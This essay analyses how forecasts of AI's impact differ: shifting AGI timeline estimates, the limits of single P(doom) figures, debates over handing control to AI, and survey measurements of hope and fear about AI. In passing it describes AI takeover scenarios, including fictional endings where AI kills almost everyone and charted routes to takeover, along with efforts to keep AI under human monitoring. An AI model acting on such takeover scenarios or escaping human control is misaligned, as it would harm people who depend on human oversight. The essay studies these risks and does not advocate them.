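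The thesis that AI is a normal technology doesn't depend on AI ceasing to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) therefore told readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that those who had adopted the thesis because they were disappointed with the model GPT-5 might have misunderstood it.

Narayanan has applied the same reasoning to AI research. After Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own research and development AI was doing, he objected that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither is the same as faster progress. He pointed to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. These teams ship products moderately faster, but their output hasn't grown dramatically and the engineers still have jobs. He expects people to keep the work that falls between well-defined tasks, which is hard to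 specify but still essential.

This is good evidence about software companies, but AI research could turn out differently. Unlike programmers at a bank, researchers at Anthropic might improve the AI they use by working faster.

*AI is not normal technology* also objects that a gradual start does not show that the final change will be of an ordinary size. This objection applies more to the word "normal" than to the views of the people who use it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, described AI as transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect an even bigger change, but the two sides disagree less about its size than their slogans suggest. They disagree much more about whether the change will take years or generations.

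### How the dates have moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland regularly publish revised AGI forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows their predicted dates moving later during 2025 and earlier in 2026.

| When they gave the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
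| About the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Only rows with the same milestone, shown in the second column, are comparable. Kokotajlo's 2030 date is for AI that can do virtually everything, while his mid 2028 date is only for AI that can replace programmers, so the difference between them doesn't show that his forecast moved over the winter. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change in April mainly to coding agents improving faster than the authors had expected.

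The dates are also sensitive to guesses about the present. In August, the project's simplest method started from "coding uplift", the number of times faster that AI makes software engineers at AI companies. It assumes that the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo guessed that the current uplift is 2, the target is 20, and the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. Reaching the target would then take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which means May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.2, the wait would be 33 months. An uplift of 1.2 was the top of the range in an earlier study by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, though METR thought its range was too low. If the current uplift were 2 but the gain doubled every three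 and a half months, as Anthropic's surveys of its employees imply after a correction, the wait would be 15 months. These guesses are all defensible, and they give dates from November 2027 to May 2029.

The project also clarified in August that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. A person who expects governments to intervene could agree with every number above and still expect the Automated Coder in 2040. Charts of timelines should show whether each person's forecast makes this assumption, but few do.

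The move to 2027 came in November, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. METR reviewed internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used these estimates to calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and that the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 is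 between 35% and 65%.

That is a large revision to base mainly on one estimate. METR's figure for the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. If 1.4 is right and AI caused the same share of it, the AI-driven speed-up is about 1.3 rather than 1.7. Outsiders can't settle which figure is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues also used several other methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and warned that they had written quickly and might have made mistakes.

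*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among those who changed their forecasts after METR's report. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The round-up also has a section on the many people who remained sceptical.

Narayanan and Kapoor have fewer dates to revise, and their changes have mostly clarified what would prove them wrong. By July 2026, Narayanan was describing the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. He takes that possibility seriously, though he says he isn't very worried about it. This makes the view easier to test but also narrower, because it now covers less of what would happen if AI automated its own development, the event that Kokotajlo and his colleagues are forecasting.

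### What the two sides agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by authors from both sides, appeared in Asterisk in November 2025. It grew out of a workshop where participants from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who attended, brought the authors together and wrote the first draft.

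The agreement depends on how both sides define "strong AGI", which they take to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that does virtually everything people do just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides hold that AI will be a normal technology until roughly that point, because people can switch to other tasks when a machine takes over theirs. They also agree that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful, but they think it might still help if strong AGI arrived more slowly.

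All five also thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) by 2027 or 2028. None would be much surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They thought strong AGI would probably not exist before 2029, that people would still do most jobs at the start of that year, and that AI would not yet be able to discover new science independently. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen agreed "only barely" with these last three predictions.

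So in 2025 the two sides would have given almost the same answer to a question about the next three years, but answers at opposite ends of the scale to one about the next 20. Even where they expected the same events, they disagreed about what those events would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think a perfect benchmark score is weak evidence that AI can do the corresponding job, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The other three accept a gap between tests and jobs but think it is smaller, and they treat some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI could automate research.

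They agreed on policy more than their forecasts might suggest. Both sides want independent audits of advanced AI, protection for whistleblowers, and no autonomous AI control of critical systems. They also want governments to watch for rapid improvement that a company keeps secret, though only Kokotajlo's side expects it to turn into an intelligence explosion. Someone's position on the speed axis is therefore a poor guide to whether they want these rules, but a better guide to how urgent they think a halt is. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause because they expect automated research soon.

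### What the forecast dates refer to

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has some of the most carefully defined forecasts. The institute surveyed its standing panel in April and May and published the results in June. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

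The median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates assume that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. Panelists first estimated the probability of this, and the median was 80% in both groups. The median expert put half of the conditional probability before 2050, and multiplying that half by 80% gives a rough unconditional chance of 40% by that year. The median expert put three quarters of the conditional probability before 2065, which gives about 60% by then, so the unconditional chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

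The question also measures when experts will recognize AGI, which may be some time after it exists. A system that could do all the work but cost ten times as much as a person would not count. Someone who expects very capable but expensive AI in 2030, and cheap AI ten years later, would answer 2040 or later and appear sceptical on a chart of timelines.

AI researchers' answers in 2023 show how much a definition can matter. In Grace and colleagues' survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping a few jobs that machines could technically do, such as priest, or may not have thought the questions through. In 2026, the superforecasters also gave 2047,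 but the match is a coincidence because their question left out physical work, which the researchers' question included.

The institute measures the size of the change on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, 24% of being at level 9 and 11% of being at level 10. They therefore consider level 8 most likely, which matches the comparison with electricity that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, but they give levels 9 and 10 the same 35% chance combined.

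Experts had raised their average score since the summer of 2025 from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters had raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute compared only people who took part both times, which avoided a problem that *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out, that an average can change merely because different people answer. The scale mixes size with timing, because it measures AI's expected impact by 2040. Tom, who expects the greatest change in history but not until the next century, would have to choose a low score.

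Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports an August poll about a different milestone, whether AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Of the company's staff who responded, 91% expected this, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so most of the gap must come from how fast they expect AI to improve or what they take "Nobel-level" to mean. Working at an AI company could make a person's forecast more or less accurate, since employees see unreleased models but also have reasons to believe in the company's future. The question is only about capability, so a respondent could say yes and still expect the discovery to take 30 years to reach a hospital.

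### The evidence of 2026

AI's abilities grew faster in 2026 than most forecasters expected. METR measures the length of software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted that the best AI at the end of the year would manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Pethokoukis (2026) notes in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that the model also completed some tasks of about 16 hours, near the top of what METR could then measure. The 3.1-hour and 16-hour figures are both correct, and which one a headline uses depends on the success rate required. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities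 are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that in October an internal Claude model found, without human input, the core of a surprisingly fast method for solving a basic logic problem. The result refuted an assumption on which many results in computer science had relied. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude while guiding the approach (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). If mathematics and computer science count as science, the October result shows that both sides underestimated how soon AI would independently discover new science. Their joint statement predicted that it would not do so by early 2029.

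The proofs don't show that slow adoption is over, however. Once a computer has checked a proof, the result is finished, and nobody has to retrain staff, change a law or win over customers. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to affect mathematics first, because it has fewer of the obstacles they describe than almost any other kind of work.

Adoption at work looks much more gradual. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. About a quarter of American businesses used AI, and over 60% of computing and publishing firms did, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. The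 newsletter How to Think About Technology concluded in November that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

These figures support the claim that adoption takes time, but they are weak evidence against *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* also predicts slow adoption before strong AGI, and the loop it describes runs inside a few AI companies, so an accountant elsewhere who ignores AI does not affect how fast those companies improve their models.

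Evidence on whether automating research speeds it up would separate the two views better. If AI comes to do nearly all the research tasks at the leading companies and their models still improve no faster than in late 2026, that would count heavily against *AI 2027*, because its central argument is that automation accelerates progress. It would also fit Narayanan's prediction that people remain the bottleneck. If there is still no Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2027, the latest forecast will look too early, though it described one only as likely by then. If the companies deliberately slow down first, as Amodei has urged, the absence of one by that date won't test the forecast, which assumes no such slowdown.

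Narayanan and Kapoor have said that strong AGI in wide use within the decade would be the clearest evidence against their view. Signs might appear sooner, and the comparison with electricity would become hard to defend if METR's estimate of the acceleration kept rising, or if firms outside the AI industry handed whole jobs to AI within months of it being able to do them. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period is almost over, but the test needs a more exact definition before anyone can judge the result, because an assistant that books nine out of ten flights correctly could count as a pass or a failure.

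## Where does human choice enter a map of outcomes?

Some people who expect AI to end in disaster think nothing can prevent it. Others think governments could prevent it but won't. Both groups can get the same score on a scale from doom to optimism, because most such scales record only a forecast, a claim about what will happen. A conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen if people act in a given way, such as governments agreeing to slow AI down. A preference is a view about what people should do or which outcome would be best.

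### Two people who both say 20%

Suppose A and B each report a P(doom) of 20%, and each thinks an international slowdown is as likely as not.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doom with a slowdown | 2% | 20% |
| Chance of doom without one | 38% | 20% |
| Chance of a slowdown | 50% | 50% |
| P(doom) | 20% | 20% |

With *s* for the probability of a slowdown, each P(doom) is a weighted average of two conditional forecasts:

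P(doom) = *s* × P(doom with a slowdown) + (1 − *s*) × P(doom without one)

For A, this is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 38% = 20%. A thinks a slowdown would cut the risk by 36 percentage points, while B thinks it would make no difference, perhaps because researchers would learn nothing useful in the extra time. So only A has a reason to slow down to prevent doom. A could still oppose a slowdown because of the harm it would do, such as deaths from diseases that AI would have cured sooner, and B could still support one to protect jobs.

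Political news would also affect A and B differently. If governments signed a treaty and A and B both raised their estimates of the chance of a slowdown to 90%, A's P(doom) would fall to 5.6%. If they both gave up hope of a slowdown, A's P(doom) would rise to 38%. B's would stay at 20% in either case. Someone who followed only the published figures might think A had changed their mind about the technology.

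Even A's numbers could lead a government to overestimate the benefit of a slowdown. Countries that manage to agree on one are probably better than average at handling AI in other ways, so A's 2% may partly reflect good government in general. To guide policy, A would need to estimate how much a slowdown would lower the risk if nothing else about those governments changed.

Some researchers publish conditional forecasts. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, the most ambitious of five levels of effort, and 75% under Plan E, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Under Plan D, a small team inside an AI company works on the risk with limited computing power and little support from the rest of the company. Despite the lower risk under Plan A, he recommends working mainly towards Plans C and D, because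 he also considers how likely each plan is. *AI 2027* makes a similar comparison through two fictional endings, one in which the race continues and AI kills almost everyone, and another in which the leading company slows down.

An older survey of people working on AI safety, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, had one question about the risk from too little technical safety research and another about the risk from misaligned AI. This separated the danger that more research could remove from the danger that would remain. Someone who thought misalignment would stay dangerous even after an enormous research effort could give a lower answer to the first question.

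Opinion polls rarely include conditional forecasts, but YouGov (2026) asked about one around the start of June, and 22% of Americans agreed with Yudkowsky that if anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. In The Argument's poll, taken at almost the same time, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely. These are different beliefs. A person can agree with Yudkowsky but expect governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, while someone who rejects his claim as too certain might still think extinction likely.

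### Maps with an axis for human control

In 2018, Pew Research Center asked 979 technology pioneers, researchers, business leaders and activists whether AI would leave most people better off by 2030. As Fortune (2018) reported, the question contrasted AI that would "enhance human capacities and empower them" with AI that would "lessen human autonomy and agency". Of those who answered, 63% were hopeful. The question had no good answer for someone who expected AI to make people healthier and richer while taking over their decisions.

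Globaia's *How It Could Go* is an interactive chart of 26 ways in which people and AI might coexist. The horizontal axis shows how much control humans keep, and the vertical axis shows how well they fare. Users can also add eight routes to an AI takeover. Keaton's quiz also has an axis that involves human action, but that axis records whether respondents expect institutions to cope.

Globaia points out that most of its scenarios involve surrendering control. That reflects which scenarios its makers chose to list and is little evidence about the future, because they gave the scenarios no probabilities. If they had divided the futures run by humans into more types, the scenarios would cluster differently on the chart. The axis also shows how much control people have in the end, which can differ from how much choice they have now. People might vote freely to put an AI in charge, or they might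 stay in control only because the technology stalled.

Another part of the page compares forecasts with the risks that societies accept from other technologies, which is a kind of preference. Globaia turns the probability of a disaster by 2100, *P*, into a constant yearly risk, *p*, over 75 years:

1 − *P* = (1 − *p*)⁷⁵

The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction works out to about 1 in 20,000 a year, about half the limit of 1 in 10,000 for an existing dam. The AI experts' 3% works out to about 1 in 2,500 a year, four times the limit. The calculation spreads the risk evenly over the century, which few forecasters would do. People might also want a much stricter limit for a disaster that kills everyone than for a burst dam. Globaia doesn't convert the AI researchers' median, which doubled to 10% between AI Impacts' 2023 and 2024 surveys, because that question has no date.

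Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described twelve scenarios in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. He chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The table groups the scenarios by who is in control, using the summaries in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017).

| Who is in control | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| An AI that governs or keeps people | **Benevolent Dictator**: it enforces strict rules, and most people approve. **Protector God**: it makes people happy while hiding its influence. **Zookeeper**: it keeps some unhappy humans around. |
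| AIs that take humanity's place | **Conquerors**: they get rid of people. **Descendants**: they replace people gently, and people are proud of them. |
| An AI that interferes as little as it can | **Gatekeeper**: it only prevents anyone from building another superintelligence. |
| Humans | **Enslaved God**: they confine a superintelligence and use it. **1984**: a surveillance state bans the research. **Reversion**: society gives up modern technology. |
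| No single ruler | **Libertarian Utopia**: property rights keep the peace between humans, machines and mixtures of the two. **Egalitarian Utopia**: people abolish property and guarantee everyone an income. |
| Nobody | **Self-destruction**: humanity dies out from another cause before it builds superintelligence. |

Several of these scenarios would be hard to place on an axis of human control. In 1984, humans are in charge, but most have little say over their own lives. The Protector God hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and those people would probably say that humans were in control. Someone placing these scenarios has to decide which humans need to have control, and whether it is enough for them to feel they have it.

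In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) argues that people should ask what future they want and try to create it, rather than ask only what will happen, as if the future were already fixed. The survey that accompanied his book therefore asked people whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it and which of the twelve scenarios they preferred, as well as when they thought AI would outperform humans. In August 2017 the Future of Life Institute published charts of the first 14,866 respondents' answers, with no percentages in the accompanying text. Anyone could take part, so the charts don't show what the general public prefers.

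The survey separated preferences from forecasts, which few quizzes do. But people can't decide what to do next from a favourite scenario alone. A person might prefer the Enslaved God and still oppose building a superintelligence, because they think trying to confine one would probably end with the Conquerors.

People can also mistake a list of choices for a prediction. Blaze Media's *MIT's AI future scenarios range from 'Star Trek' utopia to human extinction* (May 2026) credited MIT with identifying 12 possible outcomes of AI. The outcomes match Tegmark's, but the article presented them as an institution's findings about the future and left out his argument that people should choose among them.

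### Can people still choose?

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says there is a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in an October lecture that people in the industry don't agree that this would be good, but "share the intuition that it is inevitable". Ball despises the idea. In November he published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which he described as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's.

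Ball argues that believers in the consensus have predicted badly so far. He thinks that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would have expected far more unemployment and far less human control than there is now. This is evidence that AI displaces people more slowly than they expected, but it doesn't show that people will stay in charge. Ball admits he could be wrong, and says much of liberalism might have to be abandoned if companies run by AI began to beat human competitors.

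A person can expect an outcome they don't want. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories and expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he thinks nobody can now stop superintelligence. His greatest fear is that everyone will die. A quiz that measured only how well he expects people to fare might classify him as an optimist.

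Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes Teslo as saying that some of AI's builders want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop by themselves. It can be consistent to keep building AI while wanting to be stopped. Suppose five companies are racing, and the chance of doom is 38% if they all continue, 37% if one drops out and 2% if they all slow down together. A company that stopped alone would achieve almost nothing, but the five together, or a government with power over them, could remove most of the risk. People asked in a quiz whether "we" can stop AI will therefore answer differently depending on whom they take "we" to mean.

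An OpenAI employee who posts as roon doubts that organizations can stay out of the AI race for long. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, roon argues that betting on AI has been the best predictor of success for decades, so organizations end up accelerating AI regardless of their original goals. That is a good reason to doubt that voluntary restraint would work, but a weaker reason to doubt a rule that binds every competitor. Such a rule might also fail if countries could not agree on it or enforce it.

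No published survey seems to have measured how many people think AI's course is inevitable. Ball relies on his impression of the industry. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI, but supporting an outcome is different from thinking it inevitable. Polls on slowing AI down don't measure this belief either, because people can want a slowdown they think is impossible. A survey could measure it by asking how likely it is that someone will build superintelligence by 2050 if most governments try to prevent it. People who gave a high probability would be those who think even governments have little choice.

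### Handing decisions to AI

In late November 2026, a public argument broke out over whether people should let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity "will — and in many cases should" safely hand authority to such systems. This view combines a forecast ("will") with a preference ("should"), and a person could accept only one of them. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay" with a handover of society. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Both men were disputing the preference, and neither remark shows that a handover won't happen.

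Mills supported the report with several of Amodei's past remarks, which are claims of different kinds.

| Amodei's remark, as Mills reports it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| In "life-critical, safety-critical cases", people will want to turn decisions over to AI (February 2026) | Mainly a preference |
| Fully autonomous weapons may be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first (February 2026) | A preference that depends on what others do |
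| AI systems will lead research projects and give humans orders (November 2024) | A forecast |
| In one possible future economy, AI systems would distribute resources (2024) | A possibility, neither predicted nor recommended |

Amodei had also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI.

Anthropic's CEO replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern, but he distinguishes that from letting it carry out a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He thinks automating tasks is clearly desirable in many cases, though companies may need to slow or stop some uses to limit job losses or to keep AI from building more powerful AI by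 itself. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different.

Observers disagreed about the reply. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz found the reply consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Williams still thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. The remarks about weapons and research fit fairly well with the distinction between governing and doing a task. An economy in which AI decides who gets what would be much closer to governing, but Amodei offered it only as a possibility.

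Human control may become harder to distinguish from a handover to AI as AI does more. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People in that world might still elect every official while depending on AI for advice that no official could check. Some might call that human control because people hold the formal authority, while others might call it a handover.

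Mowshowitz dislikes a handover too, but argues that the AI companies have no workable alternative. The only less bad plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, nobody can have both superintelligence and lasting human control, and Wang and Altman would have to give up one of them. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, hopes to keep humans in control by using AI to monitor other AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones, but he agrees that this will fail on the current path.

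A person's P(doom) is a poor guide to whether they would support handing control to AI. Pinker notes that the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Teslo quotes Alexander as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose humanity's direction. These views are compatible because he supports a handover only if alignment has succeeded. Teslo also describes a few people who would welcome the end of humanity if something better took its place, so they could think extinction likely without being pessimistic.

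### A limit on superintelligence

Five days after Amodei's reply, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the laboratories to agree on limits and to require safeguards before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than have humanity lose control over its future.

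OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* bases its case for both building AI and limiting it on the same belief, that AI should empower people and leave them in control. The proposal isn't based on a probability of doom, so someone with a P(doom) of 2% and someone with a P(doom) of 40% could both agree with it.

The proposal depends on a conditional forecast. Altman and Brockman warn that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Their warning differs from Amadori and colleagues' extinction doctrine, in which people lose control because nobody solves alignment in time.

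### Opposite forecasts, one statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It objects that the company warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, yet races to build it first. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

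The signatories' forecasts differ widely. Soares expects a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, and Yampolskiy's P(doom) is 99.99%. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement under the name Beff Jezos, also signed, as did Gary Marcus, who has long argued that today's methods have serious limits. Pinker signed five days before publishing his long essay against predictions of AI doom. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good.

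The wording gives people with different views different reasons to sign, because it accuses Anthropic both of weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Someone who wants a halt to AI may care most about the pledges, since in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. An accelerationist may care more about regulation that could favour one company over its competitors. The Center for AI Safety's own complaint about lobbying, however, is that Anthropic tried to weaken safety bills, which an accelerationist might well have welcomed.

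Many of the safety researchers who signed the statement against Anthropic have a view of the danger closer to Amodei's than to Pinker's. They disagree with Amodei mainly about whether catastrophe becomes more or less likely if a company that worries about it stays at the front of the race. Pinker and Soares both oppose Anthropic's course, despite their opposite forecasts. A chart based on P(doom) would put Amodei between them and would not show that they both signed the statement.

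## Do people's views fall along one line when they are measured?

Most studies that measure attitudes to AI find at least two scales, one for how much good people expect and one for how much they fear. Hopeful people tend to be less afraid, but the correlation is too weak for one scale to measure both. It is harder to say whether people also form distinct groups, because the usual methods produce groups from almost any set of answers.

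### How researchers test for a single line

Factor analysis estimates how many separate scales are needed to describe people's answers to a set of questions. Researchers ask many people how far they agree with many statements, then calculate the correlation between the answers to each pair of statements. A correlation of 1 means that people who agree more with one statement always agree more with the other, 0 means that there is no relationship, and −1 means that people who agree more with one always agree less with the other. The researchers then look for the smallest number of underlying scales, called factors, that could have produced these correlations.

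A statement's loading shows how closely it follows its factor. Multiplying the loadings of two statements on the same factor gives the correlation that the model predicts between them. If the statements belong to different factors, the correlation between the factors goes into the product as well:

predicted correlation = loading of A × loading of B × correlation between their factors

In *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, Schepman and Rodway (2022) report separate factors for hope and fear about AI. The statement "Artificial Intelligence is exciting" had a loading of 0.80 on the hope factor, and "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" had a loading of 0.85 on the fear factor. If hope and fear were opposite ends of one line, the factors would correlate at −1 and the two statements at 0.80 × 0.85 × −1 = −0.68. The factors correlated at −0.49, so the predicted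 correlation between the statements is only −0.33. Plenty of people who find AI exciting must therefore find it fairly sinister too.

An exploratory factor analysis estimates how many factors underlie people's answers, and a confirmatory analysis then tests whether that number fits a fresh sample. For the results to support a single line from doom to optimism, the questions would have to cover both hopes and fears, the two would have to correlate at close to −1 after allowing for random error, and adding a second factor would have to improve the fit very little. Hope and fear should also correlate equally strongly, but in opposite directions, with other characteristics, such as trust in companies.

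Other methods sort people instead of questions. Cluster analysis groups people who gave similar answers. Latent class analysis assumes that the population contains hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer, and estimates those groups from the data. Latent profile analysis does the same with numerical scores. These methods can't replace factor analysis, because people might form two groups at opposite ends of one scale, or spread smoothly across two scales without forming groups.

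### Hope and fear on separate scales

The GAAIS is one of the most widely cited scales of attitudes to AI. In *Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway (2020) tested 32 statements on 100 people. An exploratory analysis produced one factor for positive attitudes and another for negative ones. They kept 20 statements, 12 about benefits and enthusiasm and 8 about worries, such as that AI might take control of people.

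For the confirmatory test, Schepman and Rodway recruited 304 British adults in 2021. They compared the two models on a measure of how badly each would probably fit a new sample, where lower is better. The two-factor model scored 1.0 and the one-factor model scored 2.3. People's hope and fear scores correlated at −0.40. (The published figure is positive because the scale reverses the answers about fear, so that a high score always means a favourable attitude.) The −0.49 in the example above is the same correlation after the model allows for random error. Squaring −0.49 gives 0.24, so differences in hope account for only about a quarter of the differences in fear.

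The result has held up since ChatGPT made AI familiar. Schepman and Rodway (2026), in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, gave a ten-statement version to a representative British sample of 500 in 2024 and again found two factors. Arees, Guntín and colleagues (2025), in *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, collected 644 responses through links on social networks. Two factors fitted these responses far better than one, but didn't capture everything in them. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want more than 0.90, the one-factor model scored 0.63 and the two-factor model 0.85. The two-factor model reached 0.93 only after the team dropped four statements and allowed three pairs of the remaining ones to correlate for reasons other than the factors. Hope and fear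 correlated at −0.48, almost the same as in Britain.

None of the GAAIS statements mentions extinction. The nearest evidence comes from a five-item scale that Arees and colleagues gave to the same people. Its three questions about fear cover the destruction of humankind as well as job losses. Scores on those questions correlated at −0.37 with hope on the GAAIS. If hope were just the absence of fear of doom, the correlation should be much closer to −1, though this test is imperfect because the fear score also covers job losses.

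Some scales do produce a single line. According to *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, the four-item AIAS-4 has stayed one-dimensional across translations. But its items ask whether AI will improve people's lives and work, whether respondents expect to use it, and whether it is good for humanity. None asks about danger, so a separate factor for fear could hardly appear. *Attitudes towards AI* introduced a broader scale, the ATTARI-12, which combines what people think, feel and do about AI in one score. In *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety*, Juranek tested a Polish version on 332 people online and found that a single factor did not fit adequately.

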